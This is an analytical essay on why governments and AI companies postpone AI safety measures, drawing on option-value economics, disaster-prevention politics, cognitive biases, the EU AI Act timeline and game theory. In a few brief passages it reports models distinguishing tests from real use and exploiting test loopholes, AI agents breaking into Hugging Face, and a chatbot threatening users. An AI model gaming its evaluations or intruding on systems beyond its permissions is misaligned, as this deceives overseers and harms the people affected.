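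How long a bad rule lasts depends largely on its form. The American copyright law that Barnett criticised has been in force since 1998, while the executive order lasted less than fifteen months. Lock-in is therefore a better argument against detailed statutes than against rules that an official can change or that expire on a set date.

### The option value of waiting

Economists have a precise account of what people gain by postponing a decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, whereas preserving the land lets people choose later, when they will know more about what each option is worth.

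Suppose a dam is equally likely to be worth 100 more or 80 less than the wild valley it floods. Building it now brings an extra 5, so building now is worth 5 + 10 = 15 on average. Someone who waits and learns the answer will build only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average will value waiting at only 10 and recommend building now.

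The difference between 50 and 10 is the option value of waiting. In general it equals E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]), where *D* and *P* are the later values of developing and preserving, and E is the average over what might happen. It is never negative, because a person who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as one who chooses before. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had left it out. He also shows that the same mathematics applies to business investment. Waiting has this value only if people learn something in the meantime and can still act on it.

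*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies adopting AI, repeats a caution from earlier research that waiting counts as a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit to the possible loss and a meaningful decision still to make. Many delays do not meet all three conditions. A government without the legal power to stop a dangerous model has no credible right to act later, and there is no limit to the possible loss if the harm could be permanent and enormous.

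Arrow and Fisher's argument supports postponing whichever step is hard to reverse, and in AI policy people can use it to argue for or against regulation. A company that redesigns its products to comply with a rule cannot get the money back if the rule proves pointless, which is a reason to delay the rule. But nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) once a developer has published them, so there is also reason to delay publication, and perhaps to adopt a rule that requires the delay.

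Environmental policy has the same conflict between waiting and acting early, which Pindyck describes in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*. A power company cannot recover what it spends on cleaner equipment, so a government gains by waiting until it knows the equipment is necessary. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, so the government also gains by acting before they accumulate. According to Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the first effect is often larger, which favors waiting. This may not apply to the worst AI risks, because an unnecessary rule can waste no more than it costs, while the loss from an AI catastrophe has no such limit.

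Whether waiting is reasonable also depends on how fast people learn. For climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of fast tipping favour early action. AI changes fast, and people learn about some of its risks quickly and others slowly.

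Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed knowledge arrives with time whatever people do. Much of what people know about AI agents comes from running them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, therefore model both learning by doing, which risks scaling up a dangerous technology irreversibly, and learning by waiting, which delays the gains. They find that a speed limit that adapts as people learn gives the best worst-case guarantee, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A government that postpones rules while companies keep deploying new systems will learn fast, but some of what it learns may come from accidents.

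### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a harm of 1,000. Preparing now costs 10 and would cut the harm to 200, so the expected cost of acting now is 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 30.

Preparing after clear evidence costs 20 and works as well as preparing early, if the evidence comes in time. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and assume there are no false alarms. Someone who waits loses nothing if the harm was never coming. If it is coming, they lose 220 when the evidence arrives in time and 1,000 when it does not. The expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (220*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*)), or 100 − 78*q*. This is less than the expected cost of preparing early, 30, only if *q* is more than about 0.9.

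At a 1 percent chance of harm, acting now costs 12 and waiting costs 10 − 7.8*q*, which is never more than 10, so waiting is always cheaper. Even never preparing would be cheaper than preparing now, because the harm is too unlikely to justify the expense.

| Chance that evidence comes in time | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2.4% |
| 75% | 4.7% |
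| 90% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 50% |

Two people can disagree about whether to wait even if they agree on everything except *q*, the probability that clear evidence will arrive while there is still time to respond.

The example has so far assumed that early preparation works as well as late preparation, but people who favour delay would deny this. Suppose an early measure partly misses its target and cuts the harm by only 40 percent. Acting now then costs 10 + 0.1 × 600 = 70, and waiting is cheaper if *q* is more than about 0.38. So there can be a good case for delay even when the evidence will probably come too late. But if the government can replace the early measure for 20 once the evidence arrives, acting now costs only 70 − 38*q*, and waiting is cheaper only if *q* exceeds 0.75. A flawed rule can therefore be worth adopting early if it is easy to correct, even when it would not be worth adopting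 permanently.

Larger harms make delay much harder to justify. If the harm is 100,000 and its chance is 1 percent, waiting is the better choice only if *q* is above roughly 0.99, even when the early measure works perfectly. The same arithmetic could justify spending on almost any imagined catastrophe if it were large enough.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They are right that nobody can check whether 1 percent or 10 percent is more accurate. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to prepare, and if it waits, it is acting as though the probability were below the level in the table. Estimates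 of *q* also have no track record.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, many people depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. He recalled that a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commission could hardly have written good rules about traffic deaths, suburbs or exhaust fumes.

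Because governments are bound to make mistakes, Collingridge advised them to prefer decisions they can easily correct and technologies that stay easy to change. He did not conclude that they should wait.

AI policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. More than 100 experts contributed to their report, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It does not recommend a particular policy.

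It gives two reasons to doubt that time alone will settle the matter. First, a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. Second, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Collingridge expected knowledge to arrive late, but if models get better at recognising tests, some knowledge about AI may become harder to obtain as the danger grows.

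The evidence is also fairly solid for some risks, such as faked media and cybersecurity weaknesses, while for dangers from future abilities it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Requiring observed harm before any action therefore makes it much easier to justify acting on fraud than on loss of control, even if loss of control is the more serious danger.

The evidence can also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reviewed work published before December 2025 and judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to escape everyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI contained them, so the incident did not refute that judgement, but the report gave policymakers who relied on it that summer no evidence about the newest agents.

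Companies have sometimes acted without conclusive evidence. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers could adjust these safeguards later, which made it easier to act without proof of harm.

### When a demand for evidence becomes an excuse

Casper and colleagues think calls for evidence-based AI policy can prevent people from getting the evidence. They compare the debate to earlier ones over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies funded biased research and said the science was not settled. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations that urge caution about regulating. The sources are a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, the letter to Newsom about AI and a 1990 paper against climate action.

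The quotations sound alike, but people with honest doubts would use the same words. The comparison is also imperfect because by 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe.

A better argument against waiting is that the companies holding the evidence may have reason not to record it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. If nobody has to record a danger, a company can protect itself by not looking closely, and a government that waits for the company's evidence may wait indefinitely. A lack of past disasters is also weak evidence of safety, since the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully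 nine times before it exploded in 1986.

A 2024 article led by Rishi Bommasani called for evidence-based AI policy. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of its seventeen authors had business ties that the article did not disclose. Readers had a right to know about these ties, but they do not make the article's argument wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also wary of drastic measures, but they still recommend action. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favour resilience, or making society better able to absorb and recover from harm, over restricting who may have powerful AI. They argue that a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the person is selling shoes or running a scam, so email filters and careful banks may stop more fraud than limits on the model. They also fear that if only a few organisations are allowed to have powerful AI, a failure or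 abuse at one of them will do more damage.

Governments can build resilience without knowing which AI system will cause trouble, and better defences for hospitals and power grids help against human attackers too. Bengio and colleagues, who expect safeguards to fail sometimes, also count resilience among the necessary protections. But a government that relies on resilience alone assumes that no AI system will cause a loss too large to recover from, and Narayanan and Kapoor have no more past data on that question than the people they criticise.

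### Rules that produce evidence

A government can use a delay to gather more evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But ignorance is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule helps reduce it.

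They list 15 measures of this kind. For example, developers would register their most capable models, report serious incidents, let independent experts assess risks and document how they would shut a system down. The law would also protect employees who report violations. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

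Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that all this would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it. This is convincing for registration and incident reports. An independent assessment costs more and may delay a release, and if an official can forbid the release after a bad result, the process rule has become a substantive one. It is not irrational for companies to resist small reporting duties because they expect larger ones to follow. Casper and colleagues answer that lawmakers would still need to find the new information persuasive before adopting any stricter rule, and that a democracy should not avoid information.

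The people who called for more evidence have moved in a similar direction. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and his co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before policymakers make major commitments, and mentioned incident reporting without giving regulators a particular role in it. Their 2025 article in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argues that policy should itself speed up the production of evidence. Narayanan co-wrote both. Winter and Bullock likewise want governments to gather information and protect whistleblowers while avoiding heavy regulation in the short term. Bullock (2026) presents this as an alternative to "permissionless innovation", which would leave AI mostly to existing laws and voluntary standards, and to making developers prove that their systems are safe.

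In the worked example, such policies raise *q*, the chance of timely evidence. Suppose a reporting rule costs 1 and raises *q* from 50 to 70 percent. If the chance of harm is 10 percent, the rule lowers the expected cost of waiting by 15.6. If it is 1 percent, the rule still saves 1.56, slightly more than it costs. People who hold either estimate can therefore support the rule. They should still disagree about whether to prepare now, because at 10 percent, waiting with the rule in place costs about 46 in total, while preparing now costs 30.

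### What people can leave to later AI

Another reason to postpone work on a problem is that future AI might solve it far better than people can today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers this reason for a period in which AI drives perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade. On one view, people need to prepare only for alignment, since a superintelligent AI with the right goals could handle everything else and one with the wrong goals would take over anyway.

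Some advocates of early preparation agree that waiting is sometimes reasonable. If AI will soon dramatically speed up drug discovery, searching by hand today helps only in the years before then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that can reshape people's preferences, because both will probably come late. They still want a few people to become experts in these technologies.

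Other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For instance, a small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the more advanced AI that came later. AI could also damage public debate before it is good enough to repair the damage.

The chance to deal with a problem sometimes comes well before the problem does. For example, the norms countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. Treaties also take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually hold office for years, so the people in charge at the critical time may already be in their jobs.

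Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner no longer has a reason to agree to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of it.

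The worked example suggests how much this depends on timing. Suppose later AI makes late preparation free instead of costing 20, and let *q* be the chance that this help comes in time and that people in power use it. At a 10 percent chance of harm, waiting is then cheaper if *q* is above 0.875, hardly different from before. Even if AI's help is free and also prevents the harm completely, *q* still has to be above 0.7. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not take it for granted that the help will come in time or be used. Officials may lack permission to use the best systems, or may ignore advice they dislike. The preparations they recommend therefore include training officials and giving them secure access to AI.

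They think much preparation takes so few resources that it is worthwhile even if the rapid progress they describe never happens. One reader objected that the discussion assumes people can align a superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible. Moorhouse replied that even a risk that could ruin everything does not deserve all the effort, since it also matters how likely the risk is and how much people can do about it. The objection is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave a task to later AI, because that help will not come if alignment fails. The chance of getting it in time therefore cannot be higher than the chance that alignment succeeds.

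## Why governments put off prevention

Governments often put off prevention even when they have nothing left to learn by waiting. American officials have known for generations that hurricanes will reach the Gulf Coast and rivers will flood, yet the federal government spends far more on relief than on limiting the damage in advance. Natural disasters are useful for studying why this happens because there have been many disasters, and both the spending and the votes are on record.

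### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in about 3,100 US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, including payments to farmers for lost crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, including flood defences, training and emergency planning.

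Healy and Malhotra controlled for counties that always favour one party and for years that are bad for whoever holds office. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. At that rate, an extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Preparedness spending reduced damage. A 1 percent increase in spending over two four-year election cycles was associated with about 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. The increase amounted to $6.7 million and the reduction in damage to $49.4 million, so each dollar spent saved about $7.37. Healy and Malhotra then added the savings from later cycles, allowing for 4 percent interest and for the defences losing 6 percent of their value each year, and estimated that each dollar saved about $15 in total.

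Both figures are rough. The standard error Healy and Malhotra report implies a 95 percent range of about $1.60 to $13 for the saving in a single cycle, so even the low end is more than a dollar. The figures are also averages over the projects governments chose to fund. If officials picked the most urgent projects first, the next one would save less.

Short memories don't explain the voting pattern well, because relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years. Voters also ignored large preparedness projects and those a president started and finished within one term. Who received the money mattered more. Direct payments to people won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward that. Malhotra later applied the findings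 to Covid-19 in Good Authority, writing that there was no direct evidence of why voters behave this way.

Governments put off prevention even though voters say they want it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents still preferred it after reading arguments for relief, and ballot measures to fund prevention have passed about as often as other ballot measures.

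People may tell a pollster that they want prevention and then vote on something else. The two studies are also compatible if voters want prevention but don't find out who provided it. Relief follows an event already in the news, whereas few reporters cover a new culvert. Gilens and colleagues also cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Officials with that belief have little reason to advertise their prevention work, so voters don't hear about it.

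In the late 1990s the federal government tried to make prevention more visible through Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and brought in local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck near Seattle. Some people there credited the programme with limiting the damage.

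### When voters cannot tell prevention from waste

Voters may also have good reason to distrust a politician who wants to spend a lot on prevention. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, model elections in which voters do not know politicians' motives. The voters are fully rational and certain that their leaders spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect those leaders at very high rates and would punish a leader who spent more. Gilens and colleagues cite the model as one of several explanations in which voters expect officials to spend prevention money corruptly or inefficiently.

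Voters can turn against a politician who asks for a large prevention budget, even when they know their town needs better flood defences, because the request may be a sign of corruption. In an example with invented numbers, 20 out of 100 politicians are corrupt. Corrupt politicians ask for a large prevention budget 60 percent of the time, because nobody can easily check what it buys, and honest ones ask for it 10 percent of the time. Large budgets therefore come from 12 corrupt politicians and 8 honest ones, so a voter who sees one should put the chance of corruption at 60 percent, compared with 10 percent for a small budget. Honest politicians then notice that large budgets lose votes. If they ask half as often, the chance that a large budget comes from a corrupt politician rises to 75 percent.

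UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* (2022) describes a small laboratory experiment on distrust of leaders. Thirty students, in groups of five, played with real money. Leaders knew the cost of preventing a simulated disaster and could exaggerate it to the other players. When leaders could profit from exaggerating, the other players trusted them less and contributed less to prevention. Talbot Andrews, one of the researchers, suggests that governments commit prevention money to a definite plan in advance. She cites an Oklahoma mayor who embezzled $4 million from prevention funds that had no such plan.

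AI policy has a similar problem with motives. When a large AI company asks for licensing rules, outsiders can't easily tell whether the rules would protect the public or protect the company from smaller competitors. Some Republicans distrust the whole subject and, according to Kraus, often take "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship".

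### The prevention paradox

Even voters who trust their government have trouble judging prevention, because when it works, the harm that would have shown it was needed never happens. People often call this the prevention paradox, though the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the phrase in 1981 for a different problem, in which a measure greatly helps a population but offers little to each person who takes part.

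Imagine a voter who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a threat is real. If it is real, it will cause a disaster every year unless the government prevents it, and the government's measures work nine years out of ten. After one quiet year, with no disaster, the voter should lower the estimate to about 47 percent. After ten quiet years, it should be about 26 percent. This reasoning is correct, but it makes the voter less willing to pay for measures that may be the only reason the years were quiet. If the measures never fail, quiet years provide no evidence about whether the threat is real, and the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

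A comparison with somewhere that did not act can settle whether prevention worked. Americans could see what Frances Kelsey had spared them by not approving thalidomide, because European doctors had prescribed it. For the year 2000 bug, the only comparisons are disputed. Comparisons will often be harder to find for AI, since a few companies supply much of the world with the same models. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, it made it much harder to learn what harm a public release would have done. Tests and reports of near misses can supply some of the missing evidence.

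### Biases in the laboratory and in AI policy

In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther blame poor preparation for disasters on six biases. Some of these biases have strong experimental support, but applying them to AI policy is extrapolation.

| Bias | Effect on preparation | Evidence outside AI | Possible effect on AI policy (extrapolation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia | People give too much weight to the near future | Replicated experiments, mostly about personal money | Officials leave costly rules to their successors |
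| Amnesia | People forget past disasters too soon | Surveys and insurance records more than experiments | Interest fades within months of an incident |
| Optimism | People expect the loss to happen to someone else | Replicated surveys, though the way researchers measure it may inflate the effect | Each company trusts its own safeguards too much |
| Inertia | People who are unsure stay with what they have | Replicated experiments | Legislators leave existing law alone |
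| Simplification | People consider only a few features of a risk | Mixed: people sometimes ignore small probabilities and sometimes overrate them | Officials treat a 1 percent chance of catastrophe as zero |
| Herding | People copy those around them | Replicated experiments | Governments wait for one another |

Even a well-replicated bias may not carry over to public policy. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which people were much less likely to dismiss uncertain future consequences in environmental policy than in their own finances, and sometimes did not dismiss them at all.

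New Orleans offers an example of amnesia and inertia outside the laboratory. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. Officials moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named them as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra take this as a sign that concern faded. It probably did, but the drop is partly due to the 2006 figure counting residents' top two priorities and the 2008 figure counting only their top one.

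Davies and Roy-Stang apply a longer list of biases to AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025). They reviewed existing research and proposed experiments on AI, but did not run them. One bias on their list is the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so people may underestimate the chance of one. But people who keep seeing headlines about AI doom may overestimate it, and people who keep seeing a company advertise its products as safe may come to believe they are. Because the heuristic can make people either underestimate or overestimate the risk, it doesn't by itself explain why governments do too little.

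Davies and Roy-Stang also discuss base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how often something usually happens. Someone judging an AI project, for example, may forget how often similar projects fail. Officials have no base rate for AI catastrophes, so bias alone does not explain their difficulty. The remedies in the review take little effort. An AI company could require its teams to write down several possible risks before choosing which to work on, and a policy report could list its options in a different random order for each reader.

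Another experiment suggests why people might reject measures to prevent a danger they take seriously. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) found, in an experiment with financial incentives, that participants assumed expensive problems have expensive solutions. If people think about AI in the same way, someone who hears that it could kill everyone may assume that preventing this would wreck the economy. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI.

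### Worried about AI, but more worried about other things

Opinion polls on AI are fairly similar to the polls on disaster prevention. Most Americans in the September 2026 Associated Press poll thought AI had been developing too fast. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60 percent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, and that the public broadly supports strong regulation.

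Yet neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones. The states have done more. Kraus counts 18 new laws in California and mentions a Utah law on mental health chatbots.

One reason governments put off prevention is that people can favour a rule without caring much whether it passes. Politicians can usually ignore an opinion that does not decide votes. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy organisation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The ranking may have changed in the United States since then, judging by the exit poll from the November 2026 elections.

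Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction do little to make AI a higher public priority. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides that they linked to chatbots.

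They give three psychological reasons, with evidence of uneven quality:

- People avoid thinking about their own death. This comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. In the Many Labs 4 project, 21 laboratories tried to reproduce a well-known experiment on the theory and found no effect, though some of its defenders dispute the analysis.
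- People underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe how quickly AI could improve. Experimenters have replicated this bias many times, including with highly educated people.
- People engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The underlying experiments are solid, but they mainly show that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. It is a long way from remembering something to campaigning about it.

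The message test is more direct evidence than any of these because it was about AI. But it measured how people responded to messages, and few of them may have acted afterwards. All the researchers work for advocacy organisations or a campaign agency, so they have a stake in the subject but also a practical reason to find out which messages work.

Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a possible counterexample to their argument, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which raised public concern by showing a nuclear war. They answer that many viewers had lived through the Second World War and everyone knew of Hiroshima. Wiblin's account of 2026 offers another possible counterexample, since he credits Jacob Coxon's warning of extinction with helping to persuade Congress. But Coxon resigned about two months after AI agents had attacked a real company, so his audience already had a concrete example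 in mind.

If campaigners talk mainly about jobs and children, the resulting laws may mainly address those issues, although Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will create demand for broader measures against AI risk. Leicht's fear that attention will settle on the wrong problem also applies here, and the European Union's recent changes to its AI law give it some support.

### Seven years from proposal to full effect

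The AI Act allows a fairly exact measurement of how slowly a large democratic body acts, because every step has a public date.

| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 |
| The Council of the EU gives final approval | May 2024 | 37 |
| The law enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models start | August 2025 | 51 |
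| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties start for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 79 |
| Duties start for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | 87 |

The table overstates the delay in one respect, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Most politicians paid little attention to such models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The duties started 32 months after that release and became enforceable after 44 months. This is quick for a law that 27 countries had to negotiate, but slow compared with the technology. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the duties had applied for eleven months, but the Commission could not enforce them for about another three weeks.

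The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law that took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason the Commission had given for delay was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. That is a fair reason, although the EU had set the original deadline itself and could have started on the standards sooner. The postponed rules mostly concern matters such as unfair hiring and unsafe products. The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risks.

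The same amending law added a ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which applies from December 2026. Legislators thus acted within months on a harm that is easy to picture, while giving companies another 12 to 16 months to prepare for more technical duties. Trippenbach and colleagues would predict this, though a ban on a few kinds of image is also much easier to write than a standard for a safe hiring system.

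### Disbelief, rivalry and lobbying

Officials may delay because they do not believe the forecasts, in which case voters and biases may explain little of the delay. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and said that restrictions would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. An official who sincerely thinks catastrophe very unlikely is not postponing something they believe is necessary. Public speeches are poor evidence of belief, because politicians also use them to please allies and donors. Comparing officials who receive detailed technical briefings with similar colleagues who do not would be more informative. If the briefed officials become much more willing to act, disbelief was an important obstacle. Burnham spoke out within a day of his briefing from the AI Security Institute but proposed no bill on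 frontier AI, which suggests that belief is not always enough to produce legislation.

Rivalry with China could keep officials from acting even if they fully believe the warnings about AI. In late 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model whose quality set off record losses in Nvidia's stock. If rivalry is the main obstacle, we would expect governments to accept rules that barely slow their companies, such as protection against theft, and reject rules that slow them more. We would also expect governments to become more willing to regulate after a credible agreement with China. If lobbying is the main obstacle, such an agreement would make little difference, because companies would still object to the cost of regulation.

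Kraus's best evidence for lobbying comes from France. In 2022 France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, was warning that high compliance costs could kill it. President Trump's return to office cannot explain the reversal, which came a year before his election. But President Macron had supported French technology companies since 2017 and may have wanted to protect Mistral without being lobbied. Comparing successive drafts of the law with the changes that companies asked for would help show whether lobbying changed France's position.

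Researchers can also watch what happens when companies change their position. Amodei now asks for binding rules. If the largest developers all did the same and Congress still refused to pass them, the developers' lobbying could not be the main obstacle, though investors and smaller companies might still be lobbying against the rules.

The Congress that meets in January 2027 offers a test of the electoral explanation. If politicians have neglected AI mainly because it did not decide how people voted, members whose voters cared about it in November 2026 should be more willing to support AI bills than colleagues from the same party whose voters did not. Votes in the two chambers would be better evidence than the number of new laws, because the president could veto a bill that most members support.

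## Why AI companies put off safeguards they say they will need

AI companies can delay a model, pay for more testing or restrict their agents without waiting for a law. The heads of several leading companies say they need more time for this work, but they mostly ask for everyone to slow down together. One reason is that a company that delays a product loses the sales itself, while an accident would mostly harm other people. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality.

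Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay costs a company $10 billion and lowers the chance of a $2 trillion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The delay saves the world $20 billion on average, twice what it costs. But if the company could pay only $200 billion before going bankrupt, the delay saves its shareholders just $2 billion on average, so they are better off without it. They would want the delay only if the company had to pay for more than half of the damage.

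Insurers can narrow this gap by charging careless companies more. But Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company has little financial reason to prevent harm it would never pay for. Marta Khomyn makes this point in an opinion article about the sale, where she calls AI safety a public good and argues that spending on it will lose companies money unless governments set standards. Her claim about spending is too broad, because some safety work also makes a product more reliable, and customers pay for reliability.

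The calculation leaves out people who would benefit from an earlier release, such as patients waiting for a new drug. The company doesn't bear their losses from a delay either, so in principle it could also be too cautious.

### Two companies and two games

Competition adds to the problem. In a simple game, two companies each choose whether to invest in safety or skip it. If both invest, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one invests, it gets 0 and the other gets 4 for reaching the market first. The table gives one company's result in this game and two variations.

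| The company's choice | If the other invests | If the other skips |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Skip | 4 | 1 |
| Skip, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Skip, when it fears causing an accident alone | 2 | 1 |

Without a penalty, each company gets one more point by skipping, whatever the other does. So both skip and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both invested, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 2 for skipping makes investing better by one point, whatever the other company does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if regulators caught every offender, but if they caught only half, it would have to be above 2.

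Now suppose there is no penalty, but skipping alone is worth only 2 because the company fears the accident it might cause. Each company then does best by matching the other's choice, so both investing and both skipping are stable outcomes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. If *p* is the chance that the other company invests, investing brings 3*p* on average and skipping brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Investing is therefore better if *p* is more than one half. This game requires no punishment, but each company needs a reason to believe the other will invest, which trust or verification can provide.

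Companies can also escape the ordinary prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose each company would stop investing in safeguards for good once the other had skipped a round. A company that skips gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so it comes out ahead only if the chance of each further round is below one in three. This requires that companies can see what their rivals do and that no single round decides the race. The second condition is doubtful if one company might soon have AI that builds its own successors.

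### What Anthropic told its investors

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, while its rival SpaceX had devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

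The company also wrote that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ...", as quoted in Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so it could lose much of that revenue if it released nothing new for six months while its rivals carried on. If every developer paused for that long, customers would have nothing newer to switch to, and each company would lose much less. These two cases correspond roughly to the 0 and 3 in the table.

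Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it owes that money even if sales fall. Such contracts make it more expensive for a company to be cautious later.

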